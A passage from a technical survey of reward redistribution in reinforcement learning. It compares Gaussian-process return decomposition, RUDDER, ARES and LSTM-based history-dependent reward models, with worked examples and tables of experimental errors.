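Training then maximises the probability of these targets under the Gaussian process with noise variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, adjusting the network, the kernel and the noise level together. Xiao and Yu argue that squared error on the sum treats step rewards as independent, whereas their loss pools the errors of related steps.

However, the targets contain less information than this suggests. Subtracting the prediction for step $i$ from its own target leaves $y - \sum_t\mu_\theta(s_t,a_t)$, the ordinary return residual $e$, which is the same number for every step. The loss for a trajectory is therefore

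$$\frac12\,e^2\;\mathbf 1^\top(\Sigma+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf 1+\frac12\log\det(\Sigma+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I)+\text{constant}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The network's predictions appear only in $e$. Any two exact fits have the same loss under a given kernel, however differently they divide the return. With uncorrelated rewards of equal variance and no noise, the loss reduces to squared error on the sum, as Xiao and Yu prove.

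The kernel still affects where training ends because it changes each step's error signal. Xiao and Yu treat the targets as constants when they compute the gradient, so the error signal for step $i$ is the residual $e$ times the $i$-th entry of $(\Sigma+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf 1$. Suppose that in the trajectory AAB the two As have a correlation of 1, A and B are uncorrelated, and all variances, including that of the noise, equal 1. Each A then receives a third of the residual and B receives half, so the predicted reward changes less for a step that resembles others in its trajectory. If the kernel stays fixed, training on the three labelled trajectories from zero leads to about (1.80, 0.39, −1.20), which is close to the minimum-norm solution and slightly further from the true rewards.

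Xiao and Yu tested their method on four MuJoCo tasks with rewards only at the end of the episode, and ran each method five times. Their method outperformed uniform redistribution, randomised return decomposition with K = 64, and soft actor-critic without redistribution. The advantage was largest in HalfCheetah. None of these baselines fits the complete sum by plain squared error, so the improvement may come partly from scoring whole trajectories instead of samples. Xiao and Yu chose these four tasks because, they note, not every MuJoCo task suits a model of correlated steps.

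The smooth kernel above worked best in three of the tasks but worst in Walker2d, where a two-legged robot has to keep its balance. Two kernels that allow more abrupt changes did better there, and Xiao and Yu suspect that Walker2d's rewards change sharply at some points. No initial length scale was best in every task either. The method also scales poorly with trajectory length. It works with a matrix that has a row and a column for every step, and doubling the number of steps multiplies the computation by eight.

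### When one step decides the outcome

Running and swimming tasks suit all these methods. A robot that runs at a steady speed earns about the same reward at every step, so most of the variation in reward is between episodes, and a penalty on uneven rewards does little harm. Ren and colleagues found that their learned step rewards correlated strongly with the distance covered in each step.

A task with a single decisive step is very different. For example, an agent might pick up a key in half of its 1,000-step episodes, with a return of 1 in those episodes and 0 in the rest, and all other steps alike. Full decomposition would give picking up the key a reward of 1 and every other step 0. Randomised return decomposition with K = 64 would give picking up the key about 0.034 and every other step about 0.0005, so the predicted returns would be 0.52 with the key and 0.48 without it. In episodes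 where the agent picks up the key, a sample of 64 steps includes that step only 6.4% of the time, so the model has to attribute most of the return to ordinary steps. Even with samples of 500 steps, the reward for picking up the key would be only 0.33 higher than for an ordinary step.

The key still has the highest reward, so an agent with fixed-length episodes could learn to pick it up, though from a weak signal. If the agent can prolong an episode, it can earn as much from 70 extra ordinary steps as from the key.

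RUDDER's differences, by contrast, ideally concentrate the reward on the steps that predict the outcome, according to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*. An accurate predictor would predict 0.5 at the start of each episode and 1 once the agent picks up the key, so that step would get a reward of 0.5 and the ordinary steps after it would get 0. *RREDCoT* (2026) formally states the ideal that, after every step, the expected sum of the remaining rewards should be zero, and applies it to segments of a language model's reasoning. The difficulty is training a predictor that is accurate in the middle of an episode.

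*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests its method on a task of this kind, in which only the first few actions affect the final reward and all earlier rewards are noise. The method simulates what would have happened under other actions with the same random events, so the noise cancels when the outcomes are compared. This is more direct than any assumption about smoothness, but it requires many simulations for each trajectory.

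### Using measurements taken along the way

Additional measurements can also show which step deserves the credit. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for a trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, an app decides whether to send a suggestion to be active. The only label for these 12 decisions is a weekly score for how the patient feels about physical activity. The system divides the score among the decisions using data recorded after each one, such as the number of steps the patient walked in the next four hours. Experts drew a diagram that specifies which measurements lie on the causal path from a suggestion to the weekly score.

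Liu and colleagues also centre their Gaussian prior for the agent's estimates of long-term value on a fit to data from an earlier trial, rather than on zero as is usual. Each patient has only 36 weekly scores, so this choice influences the estimates considerably.

They tested the design on simulated patients based on 28 participants in that earlier trial. Across 200 simulated trials, only the version that divided up the weekly score did better than sending suggestions at random. The gain was small when suggestions had a weak or moderate effect and clear only when the effect was strong. This version also added a potential term to the reward, based on how useful patients found the app, but that term alone did no better than random sending.

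## Step rewards that depend on what came before

A memoryless reward model gives a step the same score wherever it occurs, so it cannot fit some tasks well, however it is trained. Suppose a machine has a switch that starts off and flips with every press. Each step either presses the switch and has a value of 0, or leaves it alone and has a value such as 3. The reward for a step is its value if the switch is on, and 0 otherwise. The record of a step includes its value and whether the switch was pressed, but not whether the switch was on.

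| Trajectory | Switch during each step | Return |
|---|---|---|
| press, 3 | on, on | 3 |
| 3, press | off, on | 0 |

The two trajectories consist of the same steps, so a sum of memoryless rewards is the same for both. If both are equally common in the data, the least-squares prediction is 1.5, which is off by 1.5 for each. A larger network or more data would not help, because the order of the steps does not affect the sum.

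Early and colleagues use a push switch as a test problem, with trajectories of 10 to 20 steps, and compare it with two variants. In one, every step records the position of the switch, so a memoryless model only has to multiply the position by the step's value. In the other, each step turns a dial up or down, and the reward is the step's value multiplied by the dial's new position. A model of the dial has to store a number instead of just whether a switch is on or off.

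In everyday tasks, too, a reward can depend on what came before. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and is still waiting. Another example is a reward for serving food with clean hands, which depends on whether the hands have touched anything dirty since the last wash.

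A loss that links the steps of a trajectory does not solve the problem. Xiao and Yu write that their Gaussian process method addresses history-dependent rewards because it accounts for dependencies between steps, but their network still predicts each step's average reward from that step's state and action alone. The sum of these averages is therefore the same whether the press or the 3 comes first.

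### Adding a hidden state

Early and colleagues let the reward depend on a hidden state $h$ as well, which summarises the earlier steps:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

The function $\delta$ is the update rule of the hidden state, and $h_0$ is its fixed starting value. The update comes before the reward, so the reward for step $t$ uses $h_{t+1}$, and a press counts in the step in which it happens. For the push switch, $h$ is 0 when the switch is off and 1 when it is on. It starts at 0, and the update rule replaces $h$ with $1-h$ after a press and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The reward is the step's value times the updated $h$. The trajectory "press, 3" earns 0 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 3, and "3, press" earns 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

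The learner knows neither the reward function nor the update rule nor the starting value. It fits all three to the return labels $y_i$ at once, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i-\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\hat R(s_{i,t},a_{i,t},\hat h_{i,t+1})\Big)^2$$

where $\hat h$ starts at the learned value $\hat h_0$ and follows the learned update rule $\hat\delta$. As in the memoryless model, every step reward in a trajectory receives the same error signal. The difference is that a step now also affects later rewards through the hidden state, and the gradient includes this effect. If the model underestimates the return of "press, 3", training can raise the reward of the 3 by changing what the press does to the hidden state.

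The hidden state can represent something in the world that the judge sees but the state description leaves out, such as the switch, or something in the judge's mind. For the second case, Early and colleagues mention a personal assistant robot whose owner's mood varies from day to day, and customers whose star ratings depend mostly on the best and last moments of a holiday. The equations are the same in both cases. A gymnastics routine is another example, because the judge recognises when one manoeuvre ends and the next begins, although nobody can easily write down a rule for it.

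The hidden state may depend on what happens in the environment but must not affect it. If the push switch also cut power to the robot's wheels, the same action would have different physical effects depending on the switch's position. The agent would then need a memory to predict its movements as well as its rewards, and a model fitted only to returns is not designed to provide that memory.

### Any trajectory score is a sum

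With a good enough memory, a sum of step rewards can reproduce any score at all. The only condition is that the judge always gives the same trajectory the same score. Let $\tau_{:t}$ be the first $t$ steps of a trajectory, called a prefix. Choose any function $F$ that assigns a number to every prefix, with two requirements: $F$ is 0 before the first step, and it equals the score $G$ for every complete trajectory. Now define the reward for step $t$ as the change in $F$ when that step is added:

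$$r_t=F(\tau_{:t+1})-F(\tau_{:t})$$

The intermediate values of $F$ cancel in the sum, just as potentials do, so

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t=F(\tau_{:T})-F(\tau_{:0})=G(\tau)$$

These rewards also have the form that Early and colleagues use. The hidden state is the list of all steps so far, and the update rule adds the latest step to the list. A much smaller hidden state is often enough. For the film critic who rates a film by its best scene, $F$ can be the value of the best scene so far. Scenes worth 4, 7 and 5 then get rewards of 4, 3 and 0, which add up to 7, and the model has to store only one number.

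The information each step reward can use therefore limits the scores a summed model can represent; the sum itself does not. A memoryless model fails on the push switch because its step rewards can't use the earlier press.

The identity also shows that an exact fit does not uniquely determine the step rewards, because $F$ can have any value for an incomplete trajectory. Suppose all trajectories of the push-switch task have two steps, each either a press or a 3. The table shows three ways to divide the returns between the two steps. They differ only in the value of $F$ after an initial press, and $F$ is 0 after an initial 3 in all three.

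| Trajectory | Return | $F(\text{press})=0$ | $F(\text{press})=3$ | $F(\text{press})=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press, 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 | 3 + 0 | 1.5 + 1.5 |
| press, press | 0 | 0 + 0 | 3 − 3 | 1.5 − 1.5 |
| 3, 3 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 3, press | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

If $F(\text{press})$ is 0, the step rewards are the true ones. If it is 3, the first press gets the whole reward in advance, and a second press cancels it. If it is 1.5, the first press gets its average value, assuming the second step is equally likely to be a press or a 3. $F(\text{press})$ works like the potential of the delivery robot on its hill, except that it depends on the whole history, so there are many more ways to choose it.

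As with a potential, all of these divisions have the same best policies, because every trajectory keeps its return. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove this in *RUDDER* for any such redistribution of rewards. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) gives the corresponding theorem for agents that observe only part of the state. Neither theorem covers how quickly the agent will learn. If $F$ is 0 for every incomplete trajectory, the last step gets the entire return, so the reward is as delayed as it was before the redistribution.

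Labels on trajectories of different lengths reduce this freedom. If the judge also scores the one-step trajectory "press" and gives it 0, then $F(\text{press})$ must be 0, and only the true rewards fit the labels. In Early and colleagues' push-switch data, any prefix of 10 to 20 steps could also have been a complete trajectory. Enough noiseless labels would therefore determine every reward from the eleventh step onwards, but only the total of the first ten. When every episode has the same length, the labels determine only each episode's total, and how it is divided among the steps depends on the network and its training.

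### Four networks

Three of Early and colleagues' four networks get their hidden state from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a vector of numbers, its memory, after each item. Learned gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much of the old memory the LSTM keeps, how much of the new item it adds and how much of the result it passes on, so it can retain information over many steps. They preferred LSTMs to transformers and graph networks, which exchange information directly between steps and have no single state that moves forward in time.

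All four networks begin with a feature extractor, which turns each state-action pair into a list of features $x_t$, and end with a head $\rho$, which produces a single number. In the simpler navigation tasks, each step has 32 features and the LSTM's hidden state has two numbers. Early and colleagues knew that two were enough for their tasks, but a designer working with human labels would have to guess how many are needed.

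| Network | Input of the head | Output of the head | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | features of one step (32 numbers) | step reward | sum of the outputs |
| Embedding-space LSTM | last hidden state (2 numbers) | return | the output itself |
| Instance-space LSTM | hidden state after each step (2 numbers) | step reward | sum of the outputs |
| Instance-space LSTM with skip connection | hidden state and features (34 numbers) | step reward | sum of the outputs |

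The memoryless network computes $\hat r_t=\rho(x_t)$ for each step and adds up the results, so it cannot represent the push switch. Early and colleagues call it an instance-space neural network and name mi-Net as its counterpart in multiple instance learning.

The embedding-space LSTM reads the whole trajectory and passes only the last hidden state $h_T$ to the head, which predicts the return. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars proposed this design for multiple instance learning in 2020. It has no step rewards, so Early and colleagues compute them after training. They apply the head to every hidden state along the way, which gives a partial return $\hat g_t=\rho(h_t)$, and take differences:

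$$\hat r_t=\hat g_{t+1}-\hat g_t,\qquad \hat g_0=0$$

This is the prefix identity with the network's own output as $F$, so the rewards always add up to the predicted return. But if all trajectories have the same length, the loss doesn't constrain the outputs before the last step. The head could produce −40 after the press and 3 after the whole trajectory "press, 3". The return would be exactly right, but the step rewards would be −40 and 43.

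The instance-space LSTM has the same parts, but the head's output after each step is the step reward itself, $\hat r_t=\rho(h_{t+1})$. The model sums these rewards during training, so each one enters the loss. In principle it can divide the return in the same ways as the embedding-space model, including into −40 and 43, but such rewards are harder to learn because the head would have to make large errors that cancel in every trajectory.

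The fourth network adds a skip connection, which passes the step's features directly to the head alongside the hidden state:

$$\hat r_t=\rho(h_{t+1},x_t)$$

For the push switch, the skip connection reduces what the LSTM's hidden state has to store. In the embedding-space LSTM, the hidden state must store the switch's position and the total reward so far, because the head receives only the final hidden state. The instance-space LSTM doesn't need to store the total, but its hidden state must still contain the current step's value, or at least the resulting reward. With the skip connection, the head gets the value from the features, so the hidden state only has to record whether the switch is on. This network was the most accurate on average in Early and colleagues' experiments.

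The instance-space LSTMs can also handle the key and the locked door, which are worth something only together. They can assign the key a reward of 0, store the key in memory, and then assign the door a reward of 1. Each reward depends only on the current step and earlier ones, so the agent receives it immediately.

### RUDDER and differences of predictions

Early and colleagues present differencing predictions as a new method, but RUDDER used it four years earlier. The important difference is that an embedding-space LSTM is trained to be accurate only at the end of the trajectory, whereas RUDDER's LSTM is trained to predict the final return after every step. In the *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* implementation, the loss includes the error of the last prediction plus 0.5 times the errors at all prefixes.

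The best prediction after a given prefix is the average return of all trajectories that begin that way. RUDDER therefore chooses one particular $F$, the expected final return:

$$F(\tau_{:t})=\mathbb E\,[\,G(\tau)\mid\tau_{:t}\,]$$

If the second step is equally likely to be a press or a 3, this is the right-hand column of the push-switch table. The prediction after the press is 1.5, so the press earns credit before any value has been paid. (Before the first step the expected return is 0.75, and the table counts this amount as part of the first reward.)

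These rewards depend on the behaviour in the data. If the agent follows a press with a 3 in 90% of cases, the prediction after the press rises to 2.7, and the two steps of "press, 3" get rewards of 2.7 and 0.3. The true rewards are 0 and 3 however often the agent does this. RUDDER therefore has to keep retraining its predictor as the agent improves. A summed reward model also benefits from new data, but its target function doesn't change.

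In return, RUDDER makes the agent's job easier because the expected sum of the remaining rewards is zero after any step. The agent can therefore compare actions by averaging the rewards that immediately follow them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a dealer who repairs and sells pocket watches and wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The dealer knows the sale price but not the costs of repair and later delivery. If the dealer counts the brand's average delivery cost at the time of the repair, he can average the costs at that point without waiting for each delivery. An ideal redistribution gives each step the difference between two consecutive Q-values, so a reward depends on the current step and the one before it.

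RUDDER corrects for the predictor's mistakes at the end of the episode. If the true return is 3 but the last prediction is 2.6, the agent receives an additional reward of 0.4. The rewards then add up to the true return even if the predictor is poor, so the guarantee about optimal policies still holds. A summed reward model has no such correction when it scores new episodes without labels, so the agent maximises the predicted return.

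Two other design choices address ways a good predictor can still give misleading credit. First, later states often show what earlier actions achieved. If a game displays the current score, for example, a network can predict the return from the final score without learning which actions produced it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and, to counter it, train the network on differences between consecutive steps. For Atari games, the input is the pixel-by-pixel change between two frames, together with the current frame.

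The other problem is noise. A network without memory estimates the return afresh at each step, so its prediction fluctuates even when nothing important happens, and each fluctuation becomes a false reward. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same until the network stores something new. Its errors at neighbouring steps are also similar, so they largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. The LSTM for the Atari games has no forget gate, so its memory adds up what it has stored.

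Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on several artificial tasks. In one, an agent on a grid loses 50 points if it first moves up and then right, but gets 150 points for this at the end of the episode. Any other start earns 50 points immediately, and later moves don't matter. With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed around 900 to 1,200 episodes on average to learn the task, depending on the version. The best competing method, which kept the original rewards and added a potential term, needed about 11,000. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed almost the same number of episodes as before, while the competing method needed about 36,000.

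The gains were smaller on tasks not designed around a long delay. RUDDER had a higher final score than a standard algorithm without it in 29 of 52 Atari games, and a lower one in the other 23. The clearest improvements were in games such as Bowling, where the reward arrives long after the throw that earned it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and may introduce false rewards.

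### Reading rewards from attention

Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, give up the requirement that step rewards add up to the return. Their method, ARES, trains a small transformer to predict the return of an episode from all its steps. The transformer's attention gives each step $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$ and a vector $v_t$, and the remaining layers $f$ turn the weighted sum into a prediction. After training, ARES sets all the weights except one to zero and runs these layers again:

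$$\hat g=f\Big(\sum_t\alpha_t v_t\Big),\qquad \hat r_t=f(\alpha_t v_t)$$

The result is the reward for that step. If $f$ were linear with no constant term, the step rewards would add up to the predicted return, but the layers are nonlinear, so the total can be very different. A constant term alone would also create a difference, because $f$ adds it once when predicting the return but once per step when computing the rewards. Javed and colleagues' additive model for tissue slides has terms of the same form, but its training fits their sum to the label, whereas the ARES loss doesn't include the step rewards.

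Holmes and Chi say that this freedom makes the method widely applicable, but that the method has no theoretical guarantee and only its results justify it. In particular, the theorem about optimal policies no longer applies, because it requires the totals to stay the same.

The transformer reads the whole trajectory, but the rewards the agent receives depend only on its current state and action. ARES stores one reward for each state-action pair in a table. During training, the agent gets the reward of the stored pair closest to its current state and action. If the same pair occurs twice, the later reward overwrites the earlier one. For the push switch, the table would contain a single reward for a step with value 3, whether the switch was on or off.

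ARES did well in tasks whose rewards were originally memoryless. Holmes and Chi tested 13 combinations of environment and learning algorithm, using eight environments and trying two algorithms in five of them. They moved all the reward to the end of the episode and trained ARES on records of an agent that was gradually learning the task. In ten of the combinations, agents using the ARES rewards came fairly close to agents using the original step rewards. When they trained ARES instead on small collections of random behaviour, sometimes only 1,000 or 2,000 steps, agents using its rewards did better than agents using the delayed reward in seven combinations, about the same in four and worse in two.

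These tests don't show whether ignoring the total is an advantage, because Holmes and Chi did not compare ARES with a summed reward model. Ren and colleagues tested randomised return decomposition on fully delayed rewards, giving their simulated robots the whole return at the end of the episode, but Holmes and Chi list the method as tested only on sparse rewards.

### Showing the agent the hidden state

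To maximise history-dependent rewards, an agent has to know what they currently depend on. Suppose an agent can press the switch or take a 3 at each of ten steps. If it can see the switch, it presses once and then takes nine 3s, for a return of 27. If it can't see the switch and has no clock or memory, it must use the same probabilities at every step. It earns nothing if it always presses or if it always takes the 3. Its best policy is to press with a probability of about 22%, for an expected return of about 9.

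Perfect step rewards would not change this result, because the agent still could not tell which action to take. Gaon and Brafman similarly point out that without a record of open orders, the coffee robot may learn never to make coffee or to make it all the time, depending on how often people ask for it and how much effort it takes.

Early and colleagues therefore use the trained reward model for two purposes, to supply rewards and to extend what the agent observes:

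1. At the start of an episode, the program resets the hidden state to its learned starting value.
2. The agent receives the environment's state with the hidden state appended. In the navigation tasks, this means two coordinates and two numbers from the LSTM.
3. The agent chooses an action.
4. The LSTM reads the state and the action and updates the hidden state. The head then computes the step reward.
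5. The environment moves to its next state, and the agent receives the reward together with the new state and the updated hidden state.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode ends. The program never needs to predict the return.

With the hidden state appended to the observation, the rewards are memoryless again for the agent. The current observation and action determine the updated hidden state and therefore the reward, and they also determine the probabilities of the next observation. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm therefore works without changes. Early and colleagues used deep Q-networks for the navigation tasks and soft actor-critic for Lunar Lander.

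The same construction works with a memory that has a finite number of settings. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) infers such a memory from an expert's behaviour and combines its setting with the environment's state. Gaon and Brafman learn a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of settings as it reads the agent's steps. They prove that one version of their method converges to an optimal policy in the limit if such a machine can track the reward and the agent keeps trying every action. However, their agent finds out during the episode when it has earned a reward, which is much more informative than a single return label at the end. A finite machine also could not exactly track a dial that can take any position.

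RUDDER does not add to what the agent observes. It guarantees that the best policies for the original task remain the best, but only among policies the agent can follow, so an agent that can't see the switch would still earn about 9 at most. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume that the state already contains everything the delayed reward depends on, including a record of rewards earned so far if necessary.

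Even with the hidden state, the agent may maximise a slightly different quantity from the one the reward model was fitted to. Early and colleagues fit the model to undiscounted returns but train their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. If the model adds a reward early and subtracts the same amount later, the agent is therefore left with a net gain, as with the potential on the hill.

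## How well summed models recover rewards and train agents

Early and colleagues tested their four networks on eight tasks. Three are the switch and dial problems, four send an agent across a flat square in search of treasure, and the last is their version of Lunar Lander. A program computed the true reward for every step and summed these rewards to get the return labels, without human scoring. Researchers can therefore measure how close the learned step rewards come to the true ones, which a designer working with human scores cannot do. The return error is the mean squared error of the predicted returns on held-out trajectories, and the reward error is the same measure for single steps.

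### Switches and dials

For each of the three small problems, Early and colleagues generated 5,000 random trajectories and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They repeated this with ten different splits. Each cell of the table gives the average return error followed by the average reward error.

| Network | Visible switch | Push switch | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.030 / 0.002 | 3.337 / 0.086 | 5.489 / 0.954 |
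| Embedding-space LSTM | 0.008 / 0.003 | 0.663 / 0.206 | 0.434 / 0.244 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.062 / 0.004 | 0.262 / 0.021 | 0.111 / 0.026 |
| Instance-space LSTM with skip connection | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.140 / 0.012 | 0.121 / 0.022 |

The memoryless network does well only when every step records the position of the switch. On the push switch, the embedding-space LSTM has a fifth of the memoryless network's return error but more than twice its reward error. The LSTM's reward error varied a lot between runs (standard error 0.100), so this case alone proves little. Early and colleagues also point to the dial, where the plain instance-space LSTM predicts returns better than the skip-connection version but predicts step rewards worse. Both differences are well within the noise.

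### Four treasure hunts and a moon landing

In the four navigation tasks, the agent moves on a square with sides of length 1. At each of 100 steps it moves 0.1 up, down, left or right, or stays still, and random noise shifts it slightly. The state contains only the agent's two coordinates. The treasure is a 0.2 by 0.2 zone, and the reward there depends on something the coordinates don't include.

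| Task | Reward for a step in the treasure zone |
|---|---|
| Timer | −1 during the first 50 steps, +1 afterwards |
| Moving | +1, but the zone slides left and right by 0.02 per step |
| Key | +1 if the agent has already visited a second zone that holds a key, otherwise 0 |
| Charger | the agent's charge, which grows by 0.02 per step in a charging zone, up to 1 |

The missing information is the time in Timer and Moving, and where the agent has been in Key and Charger. Charger also requires a trade-off between charge and time in the treasure zone. An agent that leaves the charging zone with a charge of 0.92 and then spends 48 steps in the treasure zone earns 44.2, while one that leaves with a charge of 0.48 and spends 70 steps there earns 33.6.

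In Lunar Lander, the craft has to land on a pad, stay there for 50 steps, take off and hover in a zone above the pad until the episode ends. Until the 50 steps are complete, each step on the pad earns 1. After that, each step without ground contact earns 1, and each step in the hover zone earns another 1. A bonus of up to 0.2 per step rewards slow, upright flight near the right position. The state's eight numbers include the craft's position, speed and angle, but not how long it has spent on the pad.

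To get varied returns in the navigation tasks, Early and colleagues had a program choose actions at random and keep a trajectory only if it did not already have too many of the same kind, stopping at 5,000. In Timer, where the treasure's reward changes sign after step 50, the program grouped trajectories by how many treasure steps they had before and after the change, and kept at most ten from each group. This gives the reward model the variety it needs, but the filter requires knowing when the sign changes, which the model is supposed to discover.

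The same procedure would have taken far too long for Lunar Lander, so Early and colleagues took 12,000 trajectories from agents trained on the true rewards and kept 9,762 after filtering. They defend this as a useful test on purposeful behaviour, but a designer who needs a reward model would not have such agents.

### Good returns from bad step rewards

The first table gives the return errors that Early and colleagues found, and the second gives the reward errors.

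| Return error | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Instance-space LSTM with skip connection | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

| Reward error | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander (× 0.00001) |
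|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| Instance-space LSTM with skip connection | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

The navigation figures are averages over ten runs. The Lunar Lander figures cover the best five of ten runs and use rewards divided by 100.

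The network with the skip connection has the lowest reward error on all five tasks and the lowest return error on three. The embedding-space LSTM has the lowest return error on the other two, Key and Lunar Lander, although its lead on them is about the size of the noise. Early and colleagues attribute its good return predictions to not having to build them from step rewards. A designer with only return labels could measure only the return errors in the first table, and so would pick the embedding-space LSTM for Lunar Lander, where its reward error is 16 times that of the network with the skip connection.

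On Lunar Lander, the embedding-space LSTM has a root-mean-square error, in the original units, of about 65 points for a return and 3.5 points for a single step, although no true step reward exceeds 2.2. The network with the skip connection has an error of about 71 points for a return and 0.86 for a step.

The two errors can disagree because mistakes on single steps may cancel or add up. Let $e_t$ be the error on step $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ steps. Then

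$$\text{squared return error}=\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e_t\Big)^2,\qquad \text{mean squared reward error}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e_t^2$$

If the step errors were independent and averaged zero, the return error would be about $T$ times the reward error. For Timer, with its 100 steps, the actual return errors look very different:

| Network | 100 × reward error | Actual return error |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 21.7 | 130.8 |
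| Embedding-space LSTM | 10,180 | 3.2 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 26.3 | 7.3 |
| Instance-space LSTM with skip connection | 7.3 | 0.6 |

The memoryless network's errors add up. It can't distinguish an early treasure step from a late one, so it gives both the same reward. Suppose this reward is 0, halfway between −1 and +1. If an agent spends 20 late steps in the treasure zone and no early ones, the network is wrong by 1 on each step. The reward error is 20/100 = 0.2, but the return error is 20² = 400. With ten early steps and ten late ones, the reward error would still be 0.2, but the return would be exactly right.

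The instance-space LSTM has the opposite problem on Timer. Its return error is 18 times lower than the memoryless network's, but its reward error is slightly higher, at 0.263 compared with 0.217. With a standard error of 0.038, that increase may be chance, but the lack of improvement still needs explaining. One likely reason is that squared error penalizes a misplaced reward more than a missing one. If the true reward of 1 belongs to step 60 and the model gives it to step 61, both steps are wrong by 1, and the squared errors add up to 2. A model that predicts 0 for both steps has a total of only 1, even though it gets the return wrong.

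Reward errors cancel to an extreme degree in the embedding-space LSTM, whose loss does not constrain its outputs before the last step. In a 100-step trajectory, two false rewards of +71 and −71 would produce a reward error of 101 without changing the return. The standard error of 60 on Timer suggests that a few very bad runs account for much of the average. On Key, the LSTM did about as well as the memoryless network.

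### Runs that got stuck on Lunar Lander

Early and colleagues report that, even with the leaky ReLU output, some runs on Lunar Lander stopped improving at a return error near 2.1, while runs that got below this error often improved rapidly afterwards. The memoryless network never got below it, so the stuck runs predicted returns about as well as a model with no memory and had probably not learned to keep track of the time on the pad.

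Among the ten runs with the skip connection, the stuck ones predicted more negative rewards, and their predicted rewards varied more. Early and colleagues again attribute the greater variation to positive rewards growing to offset the negative ones. If 100 steps are worth 1 each and a model predicts −1 for 20 of them, its predictions for the other 80 must average 1.5 for the return to equal 100.

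This explanation fits a network with a linear output better than one with a leaky ReLU. The leaky ReLU shrinks negative outputs almost to zero, so the other steps don't have to offset them, though those steps must still add up to the whole return. A step with a negative output also passes back only a millionth of the usual error signal, and this alone could keep a run stuck. Early and colleagues present the link between negative rewards and the plateau as a hypothesis.

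Besides an ordinary ReLU or a sigmoid, they propose three remedies, none of which they tested:

- Better starting weights could help with an ordinary ReLU, or the designer could discard runs that never begin to learn.
- Scaling the labels down less would move the average reward further from zero, at the risk of bringing back very large gradients.
- A penalty on the variance of the predicted rewards would discourage large values that offset each other. Randomised return decomposition has such a penalty built in. The embedding-space LSTM could not use it, since it produces no step rewards during training.

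Reporting only the best five runs also makes the published results look better. Early and colleagues ranked the runs by reward error, which requires the true step rewards. Return labels would have been enough to identify most of the discarded runs, because most had not passed the plateau. But ranking by reward error can also remove runs that predict returns well and step rewards badly, which return labels can't identify. The plain instance-space LSTM's return error of 1.223 has a standard error of 0.431, so even its best five runs probably include some that were stuck on the plateau.

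### What the hidden states record

Each hidden state has only two numbers, so Early and colleagues could plot the states from the run with the lowest reward error and compare them with the information that the tasks conceal. In Timer, the hidden states of the network with the skip connection lie along a curve in order of time, with wider gaps around step 50, when the treasure changes sign. In Key, they form separate groups for agents with and without the key. In Lunar Lander, they separate clearly once the craft has spent 50 steps on the pad. The other two recurrent networks show less distinct patterns.

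Hand-written trajectories also show how the models respond. In Timer, the predicted reward in the treasure zone changes sign over two steps instead of one. In Moving, the predictions are unreliable near the left and right edges of the zone because the model tracks the zone's position only approximately. The Charger model correctly predicts a reward that grows with the charge, and only inside the treasure zone.

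The model made a serious error on one of the Key trajectories. The agent goes straight to the treasure zone without the key and waits there until the episode ends, so its true return is 0. The model starts out correctly, but its hidden state slowly drifts into the region that represents having the key, and it begins to reward the agent. Early and colleagues suspect that the way they selected the data caused the error. Their filter ensured that half the trajectories could reach the treasure with the key, but it had no category for reaching the treasure without it. As a result, agents that spent a long time in the treasure zone almost always had the key.

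The low errors on Key don't reflect this problem, because the test trajectories come from the same filtered collection. An agent in training isn't limited to the kinds of trajectories in that collection and may well try waiting at the treasure. Early and colleagues think a fourth category in the filter might have reduced the problem, but adding it requires knowing which mistake to look for.

### Agents trained on the learned rewards

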